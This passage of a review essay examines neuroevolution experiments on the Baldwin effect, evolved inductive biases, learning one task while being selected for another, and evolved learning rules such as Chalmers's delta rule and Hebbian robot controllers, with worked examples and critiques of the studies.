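None of the Baldwinian experiments comes near the size of current AI models such as large language models, which have billions of weights. Fernando and colleagues' sine network has 1,761 weights and biases, and the cheetah's network has somewhat more than 11,000. Song and colleagues used hidden layers of 32 units, and often did better with no hidden layer at all. Wong and colleagues evolved 37 numbers and ran their experiments on two consumer graphics cards. Even the larger network in *Neuroevolution Arena*, which is not Baldwinian, has only 41,344 weights.

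The main obstacle is that Baldwinian selection requires a complete lifetime of learning to score each individual, and then discards the learned weights. A cheetah's lifetime took 750 weight updates, so a population of 500 could go through many generations. If a lifetime meant training a large language model from its initial weights, a single generation of 500 would take 500 full training runs.

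## Is the behaviour already there at birth, or only a readiness to learn it?

An experimenter can test an evolved learner before any training, to see whether it already behaves correctly at birth, and then measure how much training it needs, to see whether it learns quickly. Midler and Vazquez (2026) did this with small neural networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They found no improvement at birth on either of two tasks, but on one of them evolution cut the training needed by more than 90%.

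Midler and Vazquez concluded that evolution had given the networks an inductive bias that helps them learn. But thousands of random mutations also make a network's weights larger, and larger initial weights can speed up learning by themselves. Their experiments did not include the control that would separate the two explanations.

### No improvement at birth

Each network learned by gradient descent, and Baldwinian selection acted on its initial weights. The three best networks of each generation became parents, and mutation added a little random noise to every weight.

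In the first task, a network balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It earns a point for each time step, up to 1,000, and the episode ends if the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Networks evolved by an ordinary genetic algorithm, without learning, scored 1,000 every time, as did networks trained only by gradient descent. After 2,000 generations of Baldwinian selection, networks scored an average of 5.28 at birth. Untrained networks scored 6.88, a difference that could be due to chance.

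Midler and Vazquez nevertheless saw signs of hidden learning. They fed the networks 10,000 random combinations of cart and pole positions and speeds, and recorded the force each network applied. The Baldwinian network's forces had almost the same distribution as those of the genetic algorithm's network. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 4 percentage points, compared with 41 for an untrained network. The Baldwinian network also chose the same direction as the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

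This is weak evidence. Midler and Vazquez drew each measurement from between −1 and 1, so in 80 per cent of the combinations the pole was tilted beyond 0.2 radians, far enough to have already ended the episode. Two networks can also agree by chance, because two controllers that weight the four measurements at random will usually agree on clearly more or clearly less than half of the cases. Midler and Vazquez report no test of how quickly the evolved networks could learn to balance the pole.

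### A tenfold cut in training

They did test learning speed on the second task, in which a network learns the attributes of plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it should output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The items form a hierarchy, from plants and animals down through groups such as birds and fish to single species. Networks normally learn the broadest distinctions first, because these account for most of the pattern in the data.

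Each of 100 networks trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) in its lifetime. The error at birth stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations. Midler and Vazquez then took networks from different points in the run and trained them until they were more than 99 per cent accurate. A network that had not evolved needed 1,597 epochs on average, and one from generation 4,000 needed 148.

The order of learning changed too. Networks from early generations learned broad categories before narrow ones, while those from the middle of the run learned the top two levels together. In networks from the last generations, the distances between the hidden layer's responses to different categories hardly changed during training, and no order was visible.

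The figure of 148 epochs has a standard deviation of zero, as expected if every training run began from the same weights. It therefore probably comes from a single evolved network and gives little indication of how much other evolutionary runs would vary.

### What the reviewers asked

The journal *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 with its reviews and an editorial assessment. In the assessment, the editors call the investigation useful but the evidence incomplete, and say it is unclear how much the models differ from earlier ones.

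One reviewer asked how much selection contributed, and proposed a control that trains a network briefly, adds noise, and repeats. As described, that control would carry the learned weights forward, which the experiment did not do. A closer control would change only how parents are chosen, by picking them at random.

The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery, close to the methods of Fernando and colleagues and Song and colleagues. The reviewer also objected that Hinton and Nowlan's model does not pass on learned weights, though Midler and Vazquez had listed it among experiments that do. The reviewer suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings, because the method becomes an ordinary genetic algorithm without training and ordinary gradient descent with enough of it, and both learn the task. To explain the fast learning, the reviewer tentatively suggested that evolution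 had made the hidden layer's responses to the items more distinct from one another. This would make the problem easier for gradient descent, which could then solve it without going through stages.

### Could mutation alone do it?

Mutation could make those responses diverge even without selection. The calculation below is a rough estimate that appears in neither the paper nor its reviews.

The weights start at random between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a standard deviation of 0.058. Each generation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Random steps partly cancel, so the spread they produce grows with the square root of the number of generations, as it also does in the model of mutation by Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*. If selection does not favour particular values, the spread of the weights after g generations is

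√(0.058² + g × 0.01²)

| Generations | 0 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the weights | 0.058 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Mutation alone contributes about 0.63 of the final spread, and the typical weight becomes 11 times as large as at the start.

A toy network shows why larger starting weights could speed up learning. Its output is the product of a few equal weights in a row, and the correct output is 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by all the other weights, so learning is very slow while the weights are small. With two weights, reaching an output of 0.95 takes 2.6 times as many small steps when each weight starts at 0.058 as when each starts at 0.63. With three weights, it takes 11 times as many, close to the actual reduction by a factor of 10.8. The match is partly luck, because a real network has many units, random signs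 and non-linear responses, but it shows that larger weights could plausibly have an effect of this size.

Larger initial weights can also change the order of learning. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which networks learn. In the "rich" regime, typical of small initial weights, the hidden layer's responses change a great deal and learning goes through stages. In the "lazy" regime, which large initial weights can cause, these responses hardly change. In the experiment in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), networks with small initial weights learned much more slowly than networks with large ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives the shift from broad to narrow categories. It also reports that items a network treated alike had similar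 hidden responses only if the network's weights had started small.

The latest networks in the evolutionary run look lazy, since their hidden responses stayed distinct and hardly changed. Larger random weights would also explain why the error at birth sometimes rose, because they make wrong answers more extreme. They might explain the pole-balancing forces too, since larger weights tend to produce larger and more varied forces, and both the Baldwinian and the ordinary genetic algorithm had added 2,000 rounds of noise of the same size.

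None of the comparison networks had accumulated mutations without selection. The quickest check would be to train a new network whose initial weights have a spread of 0.63. If it also needs about 148 epochs, the result does not require selection. Another check would be to shuffle the attributes among the items before training the evolved network. The network should lose its advantage if it inherited information about particular items, such as canaries, but not if it only inherited larger weights.

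Selection may still have contributed. A lifetime lasted 100 epochs and even the latest network needed 148, so faster learners would always have scored better. If larger weights made them faster, selection could have increased the weights more quickly than mutation alone. The networks would then have inherited a real but general bias that speeds up learning without containing any knowledge of the task.

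*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* measures how much learning improved each simulated robot, and this gain grew over the generations. In a control experiment where every offspring received a random body instead of the inherited one, the gain still grew, but less steeply, so the evolution of better bodies explained only part of the growth. Ge and Cheng also say that testing for Baldwinian dynamics in their own system would need separate experiments that remove possible causes.

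### The direction and strength of a bias

Correct behaviour at birth does not show how readily a learner would learn something else. Turney separated these two properties in a model with 32 yes-or-no questions. For each question, an individual inherits an answer it leans towards, called the direction, and a strength between 0 and 1. It then sees a training answer. If the two answers differ, the individual keeps the inherited one with a probability equal to the strength, and otherwise adopts the training answer.

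Each training answer and each test answer has a small probability of being wrong, called the noise level. An individual scores only if it matches all 32 test answers. One that relies entirely on correct inherited answers fails only if a test answer is wrong, but one that relies entirely on training can also fail because a training answer is wrong. At a noise level of 1 per cent, the first matches the whole test 72 per cent of the time and the second 53 per cent.

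A strong bias is best if its direction is correct and disastrous if it is wrong. Turney predicted that selection would first weaken the bias, then strengthen it once most directions were correct. This happened in populations of 1,000 individuals over 10,000 generations. Nearly all directions became correct at every noise level, but the final strength of the bias varied.

| Noise level | Final strength of the bias | Final fitness | Fitness with learning only |
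|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

At the lowest noise level, the strength ended close to 0.5, the value mutation alone would push it towards. At that level, raising the strength of one correct answer from 0 to 1 improves fitness by only about 0.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent at the highest noise level.

The right answers became innate in all three populations, but the populations would respond differently if those answers changed. If the correct answer to one question were reversed, then, leaving noise aside, an individual with a strength of 0.54 would follow its training on that question 46 per cent of the time, and an individual with a strength of 0.79 only 21 per cent. A test of which answers individuals lean towards at birth would not reveal this difference.

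Turney also fixed the strength instead of letting it evolve. At 1 per cent noise, a population with a strength of 0.25 passed a fitness of 0.5 within 24 generations but ended at 0.77. With a strength of 0.75, it took 6,443 generations to pass 0.5 and ended at 0.91. Raising the strength steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 generations worked best, with high fitness from the start and 0.98 at the end.

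### Bodies that make learning easier

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021), offspring could not inherit a trained controller. The genome described only a simulated body, with a head and up to ten limbs. Each individual started with a random neural network as its controller and learned to move by reinforcement learning, over 5 million interactions with its surroundings. Its fitness was the reward it earned at the end of training. The program repeatedly picked four individuals at random and added a mutated copy of the fittest one's body to the population.

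Within about ten generations, successful lineages needed only half as long to reach a fixed level of reward. Early performance did not count towards fitness, so Gupta and colleagues call this a stronger form of the Baldwin effect. They suggest that stable, energy-efficient bodies are easier to control, which improves the final result and speeds up learning. Selection for the final result would then favour faster learning too.

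However, an individual that ends with a higher reward will usually reach a given level sooner, even if its learning curve has the same shape. If the reward rises exponentially towards a ceiling of 1, it reaches 0.9 after 2.3 units of time. If the ceiling is 2 and the relative pace is the same, it reaches 0.9 after 0.6 units. In Gupta and colleagues' example, an eighth-generation body ended with twice the reward of its first-generation ancestor and passed the ancestor's final level in a fifth of the time. Much of that speed-up could come from the higher ceiling.

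Their tests on new tasks are better evidence of a readiness to learn. They took the best bodies from three environments and trained new controllers for eight tasks, such as climbing a slope and steering a ball. Bodies that had evolved to push a box over rough ground did better on seven of the eight than bodies that had evolved on flat ground. When the controllers got a fifth of the training, the advantage was larger and held on all eight. Since every controller started from scratch, the advantage must have come from the bodies.

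### What the learners inherited

| Experiment | Finished behaviour at birth | Bias | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan | No, after 50 generations | About 11 of 20 connections already correct | Fewer guesses needed |
| Turney | Yes, as correct leanings | Final strength of 0.54 to 0.79 | Not part of the model |
| Fernando and colleagues, sine waves | A sine wave, but not the required one | Towards sine waves | Good fit after five steps |
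| Gupta and colleagues | No | Bodies that are easier to control | Time to a fixed level halved |
| Midler and Vazquez, items and attributes | No | Possibly just larger weights | 148 epochs instead of 1,597 |

The variety of tasks explains the sine-wave result, because no single curve fits every wave. But it cannot be why performance at birth failed to improve in Midler and Vazquez's networks, since each population faced a single fixed task and the genetic algorithm without learning found weights that solved it.

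A short lifetime doesn't explain the failure either. Keesing and Stork's networks became better at birth when they had too little training to make up for a poor start, but the item-learning networks also had too little training to finish. When lifetimes are short, selection still favours only what improves the score at the end. That may be a start closer to the answer or a faster way of learning, and mutation probably produces larger weights much more easily than correct ones.

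Part of the difference could come from how much learning itself reduces fitness. Midler and Vazquez scored their networks only after training, so mistakes at birth did not directly lower fitness. Grimmer's model does penalise early mistakes. Young birds must learn to recognise predators, and each failure carries a fixed risk of death. If the risk is 1 per cent, a bird that fails 50 times while learning has a 61 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 90 per cent for a bird that fails 10 times, even if both end up equally skilled. Like Mayley's continual assessment, this penalty favours both good behaviour at birth and fast learning. Turney's model provides more direct evidence, because only the noise level changed, and making learning less reliable led to a stronger inherited bias.

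The other experiments in the table differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate a cause. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) varied the conditions within one design, although its outer loop used gradient descent instead of selection. An agent chose repeatedly between a safe option, which always gave a reward of 0, and an uncertain one. The uncertain option's average reward was fixed within each lifetime but varied between lifetimes around −1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the uncertain option is better in only 0.04 per cent of lifetimes, so trying it is a waste. With a standard deviation of 2, it is better in 31 per cent.

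Even then, learning is worthwhile only if the agent can find out which option is better early enough to use the answer. Lange and Sprekeler calculated where this stops being possible, and their trained networks broadly matched the calculation. In a maze, agents with short lifetimes always walked to a small reward in a fixed place, while agents with long lifetimes searched for larger rewards whose location changed. An inborn behaviour can therefore be best even where learning would eventually do better. *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) reports a related effect in populations evolving in an environment that changed in cycles, where learning led evolution to a different genetic make-up depending on how fast individuals learned relative to the changes.

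Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks under identical conditions, close to the point where learning stops being worthwhile. The networks differed only in their random initial weights, but some never tried the uncertain option while others learned which option was better. A single evolved network therefore cannot show what its conditions usually produce, and the figure of 148 epochs probably describes a single network.

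## What happens when individuals learn one thing but are selected for another?

Selection can find starting points from which learning one task also improves performance on another. In most of the experiments so far, individuals learned the same task that determined their fitness. In *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, Nolfi, Elman and Parisi (1994) instead selected simulated animals for how much food they ate, while the animals learned during their lives only to predict what they would sense next. Populations that learned to predict ate more on average than populations that learned nothing, and researchers still disagreed about the reason years later.

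### Animals that learn to predict

Each animal lived on a grid with ten pieces of food, and ate a piece by stepping on its cell. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes the animal's network. Two inputs gave the angle and distance of the nearest food, and two more encoded the action the animal was about to take (turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still). Seven hidden units connected the inputs to four outputs. Two outputs chose the next action, and the other two predicted the angle and distance of the nearest food after the current action.

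After the animal acted, its sensors provided the correct value for its prediction, so learning needed no teacher. Backpropagation reduced the prediction error by changing the weights into the hidden units and the weights from the hidden units to the prediction outputs. It never changed the weights from the hidden units to the action outputs, and the animal received no signal about how well it was foraging. Learning could still change its behaviour because both pairs of outputs depended on the same hidden units.

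The population had 100 animals. The 20 that ate most over their lifetimes each left five copies of the weights they were born with, and mutation added a random amount to five weights in each copy. Nolfi and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with learning and ten times without.

Learners ate more on average than non-learners, and the difference was statistically significant from generation 25. The best animals did equally well with or without learning. After the first few generations, animals also became better at finding food during their lives as they learned to predict, although prediction never counted towards their fitness. Evolved animals predicted no better at birth than those of the first generation, but they had inherited a readiness to learn and so learned to predict better from the same experience.

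The improvement in foraging came very early in life. Later in life, foraging got worse again as learning continued.

### Two surfaces over the same weights

Nolfi and colleagues explained the result with two surfaces over a map in which each point is a possible set of weights. The height of one surface shows how well a network with those weights forages, and the height of the other shows how well it predicts. Learning moves an animal uphill on the prediction surface, whether or not its foraging improves. In some regions, where Nolfi and colleagues call the surfaces "dynamically correlated," moving uphill on the prediction surface also improves foraging, at least on average. An animal born in such a region will eat more over its lifetime than one that forages equally well at birth but starts elsewhere.

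In a small example, an animal has a network with two weights, x and y, and lives for five stages. In each stage it eats 10 − |x| − |y| pieces of food, where |x| is the size of x regardless of sign, so foraging is best at x = 0 and y = 0. Prediction depends only on x and is best at x = 5. Learning raises x by 1 between stages and leaves y unchanged.

| Animal | x and y at birth | Total food without learning | Food in each stage with learning | Total food with learning |
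|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 and 0 | 40 | 8, 9, 10, 9, 8 | 44 |
| B | 0 and 2 | 40 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 30 |
| C | 0 and 0 | 50 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 40 |

A and B forage equally well at birth, but learning to predict improves A's foraging and worsens B's. Selection favours C, the perfect forager, when there is no learning, but favours A when there is, because A passes through the best foraging weights in the middle of its life. A's foraging improves and then declines, as the simulated animals' foraging did.

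The example may also explain why good foraging did not become fully innate. Animals that began badly lost food, which normally favours genetic assimilation. Nolfi and Floreano argue that assimilation remained incomplete because evolved animals learned so quickly that a poor start lost them little food, and because weights a few learning steps away could be many mutations away, which is Mayley's problem of neighbourhood correlation. A simpler reason is that being born at the foraging peak is a disadvantage if learning then moves the animal off it. The genome contained only weights, so it had no gene for switching learning off.

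Dynamic correlation explains where learners should start, but it does not explain why learning populations ate more on average. In the example, the best total in the table is lower with learning (44) than without it (50).

### Can learning anything repair mutation damage?

Harvey proposed in 1996 that prediction had no special role. Selection in the experiment was very strong. Without mutation, one animal's descendants could fill the population in three generations, since each parent had five offspring and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The population therefore consisted mostly of copies of one good forager, slightly damaged by mutation. Learning that undid some of this damage would raise average fitness but wouldn't help an undamaged animal, which would explain why learning improved the average but not the best.

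In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) argue geometrically that learning an unrelated task can undo damage. Point A is the weights that are best for the original task, B is those weights after damage, and C is where the new learning leads. Suppose performance on the original task depends only on the distance from A, and learning moves the weights in a straight line from B to C.

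Call the distance from A to B r, and the distance from A to C d. Draw a circle around A that passes through B. If C lies inside the circle, learning first brings the weights closer to A. If C lies outside it, this still happens unless B is on the side of the circle facing C. More exactly, it fails only if the angle between B and C, seen from A, is smaller than θ, where

cos θ = r/d

This angle is always less than 90 degrees, so in two dimensions learning helps at first for at least half the possible positions of B. If C is twice as far from A as B is, θ is 60 degrees and learning fails to help for a third of the positions. The share where it fails falls to a quarter with three weights and about 1 per cent with 20. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given direction, so B rarely lies on the side facing C.

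The gain may be small even when it is very likely. Suppose the distances are the same, but the lines from A to B and from A to C meet at a right angle. Moving from B towards C then brings the weights at most 11 per cent closer to A than they were at B. After 40 per cent of the path, they are as far from A as when they started, and they keep moving away for the rest of it.

Harvey and Stone tested the idea on a network that had learned 100 pairs of patterns. They disturbed its weights at random and trained it on five new pairs. After one pass through the new pairs, performance on the original 100 had improved in 65 per cent of 380 runs, and more than half the runs were still better after 50 passes. When they disturbed the weights by training on other patterns instead, 63 per cent of runs improved after the first pass, but fewer than half were still better after the fifth. The effect was real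 but weaker than the geometry predicts. Harvey and Stone attribute this to their simplified assumptions, since learning does not normally move weights in a straight line.

Harvey produced a similar rise in average fitness without a neural network, as Carse and Oreland describe in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*. Each genome was a list of 50 numbers. Selection favoured lists close to one target, while learning moved each list a little towards a different target. So relearning can in principle produce the pattern that Nolfi and colleagues found, but this leaves open whether it did so in their animals.

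### Animals whose ancestors never learned

If Harvey was right, prediction learning should also help mutated animals that forage well but whose ancestors never learned. Nolfi tested this and found that learning made them significantly worse at foraging. In *How learning and evolution interact* (Nolfi, 1999), he concluded that, at least in this case, the benefit came from the interaction between learning and evolution.

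Carse and Oreland rebuilt the simulation and got the same result. They ran it 20 times with learning and 20 times without, for 50 generations each time, and took the best animal from each final population. They then measured how much these animals and their mutated copies ate in a lifetime of 5,000 actions.

| Animals tested | Food eaten without learning | Food eaten with learning |
|---|---|---|
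| Best animals, ancestors never learned | 674 | 242 |
| Their mutated copies | 351 | 192 |
| Best animals, ancestors learned | 490 | 646 |
| Their mutated copies | 315 | 406 |

When the ancestors had never learned, learning cut the mutants' food from 351 to 192, although Harvey's account predicts a rise. When the ancestors had learned, learning raised food by 32 per cent for unmutated animals and by 29 per cent for their mutants. The unmutated animals had no new damage to repair, so the mutants should have gained more if learning worked mainly by repairing mutations.

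These results are strong evidence against relearning as the main explanation here, but they do not rule out a brief recovery. In Harvey and Stone's geometric account, damaged weights might briefly move closer to the good ones and then much further away, so the total over a lifetime would show only a loss.

The animals whose ancestors never learned may also have been unusually easy to disrupt. In their lineages, the weights leading to the prediction outputs had no effect on fitness, so mutations could accumulate in them. Each copy of the 56-connection network receives five mutations, each changing a weight by up to 1 in either direction. Over 50 generations, each prediction weight would mutate four or five times, adding a standard deviation of about 1.2. During learning, large random prediction weights can send large corrections back to the hidden units, which also control foraging. A fairer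 test would give these animals small prediction weights before they start to learn.

### A third explanation

Nolfi's test supports the claim that selection had prepared the learners for prediction learning, but it does not show that this preparation raised average fitness. Carse and Oreland found that the parents chosen in each generation ate about the same amount with or without learning. The learning populations ate more only after mutation. In the table, mutation reduces the amount eaten by 48 per cent in animals that did not learn and whose ancestors did not learn, and by 37 per cent in learners whose ancestors learned.

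Carse and Oreland suggest that the cause is how the network chose actions. The program rounded each action output, a number between 0 and 1, to 0 or 1. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 meant "turn left", while 0.49 and 0.51 meant "turn right", so a tiny change in the weights could reverse an action. An animal with outputs close to 0.5 might forage very well but have mutated offspring that foraged badly.

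An animal whose good behaviour would be spoiled by small changes in its weights scores as well as one with safer weights, as long as it doesn't learn. Learning changes its weights during its life, so it is likely to make the same kind of mistakes as its mutated offspring and eat less. Selection then favours animals whose behaviour survives small changes in the weights, which also protects their offspring from the effects of mutation.

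The action outputs were on average 0.24 from the threshold in the best animals that evolved with learning and 0.21 in those that evolved without it. Animals whose outputs were closer to the threshold tended to lose more food when mutated, with a correlation of −0.89 in the lines without learning and −0.60 in those with it. Carse and Oreland call their explanation tentative. The difference in distance is small, and the correlations do not show that it caused the higher average. An experiment with graded movements, where a small change in output makes a small change in behaviour, would be a more direct test.

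This explanation and dynamic correlation can both be true. Dynamic correlation explains why learning improved foraging in animals whose ancestors had learned, and resistance to mutation may explain why their populations ate more on average.

### Training half a skill

Stone, Harvey's co-author on the unicycling paper, later studied a milder mismatch, in which individuals practised only part of what selection scored. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) built on free-lunch learning, in which someone who has forgotten a language and relearns some of its words may recover others without studying them. In neural network models, this happens because each weight helps to store many associations. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that the recovery becomes more likely in these models as the number of weights increases.

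Another two-weight example shows how selection can use this. Suppose an individual with weights x and y gets one part of a skill right when x + y = 2 and the other when x = 1. Individuals practise only the first part, which moves their weights to the nearest point where x + y = 2. An individual born at (0, 0) gets both parts wrong, but practice moves it to (1, 1), where both are right. An individual born at (1, 0) gets the unpractised part right at birth, but practice moves it to (1.5, 0.5), where that part is wrong. If selection scores both parts after practice, it favours the first individual.

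Stone evolved populations of 1,000 networks, each with 20 weights, on 20 input-output pairs. The networks learned ten of the pairs, but their fitness depended on all 20. Errors after learning counted for 95 per cent of the total and errors at birth for 5 per cent. Any output more than 0.1 from its target counted as a complete failure.

After about 30 generations, learning the ten practised pairs also brought the error on the ten unpractised pairs almost to zero. In a control condition, Stone chose the inputs so that learning one set could not affect the other. Those populations needed about 60 generations just to bring the total error on the unpractised pairs below 1, the penalty for a single failure. Populations without learning were slowest. Performance at birth on the unpractised pairs also improved faster with free-lunch learning than in either control.

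To answer Harvey's argument that almost any learning would help, Stone ran a control that replaced the practised pairs with new random ones in every generation. Evolution was slower than in any of the three main conditions. But the new pairs also changed which weights were correct, because with 20 weights and 20 pairs, normally only one set of weights gets every pair right. This may partly explain the slower evolution.

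### Agreement along the usual path

In all these experiments the researchers fixed what individuals learned, so selection could change only where learning began. In some other experiments, the inner objective also evolves. In Nolfi and colleagues' simulation, changing the starting point was enough to make better prediction go together with better foraging for part of an animal's life. But learning still responded only to prediction errors, so it would not correct an animal whose predictions improved while it ate less. Late in life, animals do seem to have predicted better while eating less.

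How long the agreement lasts depends on the length of the lifetimes over which selection acted. If animal A in the first example lived for ten stages instead of five, x would keep rising until it reached 5. A would then predict perfectly but eat only five pieces of food per stage, half as many as at its best. No ancestor lived long enough for selection to act on this decline.

Whether learning helps with the selected task can also depend on exactly what is learned. Carse and Oreland took mutated copies of their best learners, whose ancestors had learned to predict the clockwise angle to the nearest food, and trained them to predict the anticlockwise angle. This training made the animals worse at finding food, even though both angles give the same information about where the food is.

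## What happens when selection designs the learning rule?

Selection can produce a learning rule that works on new tasks if the rule's ancestors were tested on enough different tasks. If they were tested on only one, the rule tends to suit that task and be nearly useless on others. Chalmers found both results in the same series of experiments (*The Evolution of Learning*, 1990). In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the learning method, and selection could change only where learning started or, as in Fernando and colleagues' networks, settings such as the learning rate. Chalmers instead let selection design the learning method, using genomes that contained a rule for changing weights but no weights.

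### A learning rule in 35 bits

Chalmers used the simplest kind of network, in which every input connects directly to a single output unit. Four numbers are available at each connection: the input's activity a, the network's output o, the correct output t, and the current weight w. The rule changes the weight by a weighted sum of these four numbers and their six pairwise products:

Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

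All connections use the same formula, so the eleven values of k make up the whole rule. The genome encodes them in 35 bits. Five bits encode k₀, which is either zero or a power of two between 1/256 and 64, with a plus or minus sign. Three bits encode each of the other ten, which can be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

One setting gives the delta rule, a well-known method for training such networks. If k₀ is 4, k₈ is −2, k₉ is 2 and the rest are zero, the formula becomes

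Δw = 4(−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o)

The weight changes in proportion to the error, t − o, and only if the input is active. One of Chalmers's runs evolved this rule at half the rate, with k₀ = −2, k₈ = 2 and k₉ = −2.

To illustrate one update with that evolved rule, suppose a network has one active input with a weight of 0.3, one inactive input with a weight of −0.5, and a bias input, which is always active, with a weight of 0.1. The active weights add up to 0.4, which the output unit converts to an output of about 0.6. The correct output is 1. The rule changes the weight of each active input by −2 × (2 × 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 1 × 1) = 1.6 and leaves the weight of the inactive input unchanged. The new weights are 1.9, −0.5 and 1.7, and the output for the same pattern rises to 0.97.

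Chalmers prepared 30 tasks, each requiring a yes-or-no answer to patterns of two to seven inputs. One task was to detect whether the fifth input was on, and another to recognise one particular pattern. For each task, a network started with random weights between −1 and 1 and went through the examples ten times, adjusting its weights by the rule. Its score was 100 per cent minus its average error, so guessing would give about 50 per cent. A rule's fitness was its average score over the tasks in that run, usually 20. The population had 40 rules and evolved for 1,000 generations.

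Rules in the first generation scored between 40 and 60 per cent. The best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3 per cent, ranging from 79.2 to 98.3. Two of them were the delta rule, though one had a low learning rate and scored only 89.6 per cent. Two others were close variants of the delta rule and scored 97.6 and 98.3 per cent.

Chalmers estimated that the delta rule appeared in about a fifth of all runs. Only 23,040 of the 34 billion possible genomes encode the delta rule with any learning rate, so a run's 40,000 genomes, if drawn at random, would include one about 3 per cent of the time. However, Chalmers acknowledged that he chose the formula knowing it contained a good rule. The experiment shows that selection can find such a rule among many poor ones, which is easier than inventing one without a formula known to contain it.

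### One task or twenty

Chalmers then varied the number of tasks used during evolution from 1 to 20, with ten runs for each number he tried. After each run, he tested the best rule on ten tasks that had not been used to evolve it.

| Tasks during evolution | Score on those tasks | Score on ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 53% |
| 2 to 9 | about 90% | above chance, but well below the score on the old tasks |
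| About 10 | about 90% | almost equal to the score on the old tasks |
| 20 | 92.3% | 91.9% |

A rule can do well on one task without being useful for learning. When the task is to recognise one pattern, the correct answer is "no" for 11 of the 12 examples. A rule that lowers the weight of every active input, whatever the correct answer, soon makes the network answer "no" to everything, which scores about 92 per cent. On the seven other tasks Chalmers printed with the same inputs, this rule would average 49 per cent. He got similar figures when he evolved rules on a single task, though those rules may have worked differently.

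Adding tasks removes such shortcuts. A rule that doesn't use the correct answers works the same way on all tasks with the same inputs, so it cannot do well on tasks that require opposite answers. The example also fits Chalmers's explanation of why a single task did not lead to higher scores than 20 tasks did. He suggested that one task offers more ways of doing fairly well, and that evolution gets stuck on them.

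Chalmers considered a learning rule evolved on one task to be an innate solution in a weak sense. The network cannot do the task at birth, but its rule contains information specific to that task, and the ability emerges with the expected experience. He compared this to development rather than learning. Testing the networks at birth cannot distinguish a task-specific rule from a general one, because they all start with random weights and perform equally badly, but testing them on other tasks can.

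The new tasks in these tests came from the same pool of 30 as the old ones, and a single-layer network could solve all of them. Ten tasks were enough to produce a rule that worked across this pool, but this is little evidence of how many a wider range of problems would require.

### Robots that inherit rules but no weights

Chalmers's rules relied on a teacher that supplied the correct answer. Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Plastic Neurocontrollers for Situated Agents*, evolved learning rules for a real robot that had no teacher and received no reward during its life. The robot had two wheels and eight infrared sensors, and its network had 27 connections leading to one hidden unit and two motor units. Selection favoured robots that drove fast around a looping corridor and stayed away from the walls.

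Each connection inherited one of four Hebbian rules, which change a connection according to the activity of the two units it joins. Let x be the activity of the sending unit and y that of the receiving unit, both between 0 and 1. *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (Urzelai and Floreano, 2001) gives formulas for the rules, two of which simplify to the forms below.

| Rule | Change in weight, before multiplying by the learning rate | Effect |
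|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebb | (1 − w)xy | Strengthens the connection when both units are active |
| Postsynaptic | y(x − w) | Moves the weight towards x when the receiving unit is active |
| Presynaptic | x(y − w) | Moves the weight towards y when the sending unit is active |
| Covariance | Up if x and y differ by less than 0.5, down if they differ by more | Strengthens connections between units with similar activity |

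Each connection inherited two bits for its learning rule, two for its learning rate, one for whether it excited or inhibited the receiving unit, and one for whether it could set the direction of a wheel's rotation or only adjust its speed. The genome contained no weights, so every robot started life with small random ones, and what it learned was discarded at the end of its life.

According to Nolfi and Floreano, the best robots needed fewer than ten sensorimotor steps, each with one weight update, before they could move forward without getting stuck against walls. One robot they analysed always began by backing up until it found an object. It then turned until the wall was on its right and followed the wall. Its path became smoother on the second lap.

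Nolfi and Floreano compare the robot's first movements to instincts. Weak sensor signals passing through connections with inherited signs caused these movements, which took the robot to places where its learning rules would produce useful weights. The weights kept changing together in a regular way even after the robot's behaviour had become stable.

Abilities can become partly innate in such a design even though the genome has no place for weights. Urzelai and Floreano argued that genetic assimilation is therefore impossible, but this is true only of the weights. The robot's opening movements were inherited, and Chalmers's single-task rules contained information about the task without specifying any weights. Urzelai and Floreano also scored their robots throughout life, which favours robots that adapt quickly.

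Their own robots had a harder task. They earned points for time spent under a lamp, but first had to switch it on by driving over a black patch at the other end of the arena. Nothing rewarded the intermediate steps. Robots with evolved rules solved the task faster and better than robots with evolved fixed weights. The robots with evolved rules also adapted when the researchers changed the arena's appearance or layout, or moved the controllers from simulation to a real robot or to another kind of robot. The task stayed the same in these tests, whereas Chalmers had tested new tasks.

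### A separate rule for every connection

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, applied the idea to much larger networks. Every connection had its own rule, with five evolved numbers:

Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

Offspring inherited these numbers, but their weights started at random. The individual received no reward signal, and the reward it earned served only to select the rules.

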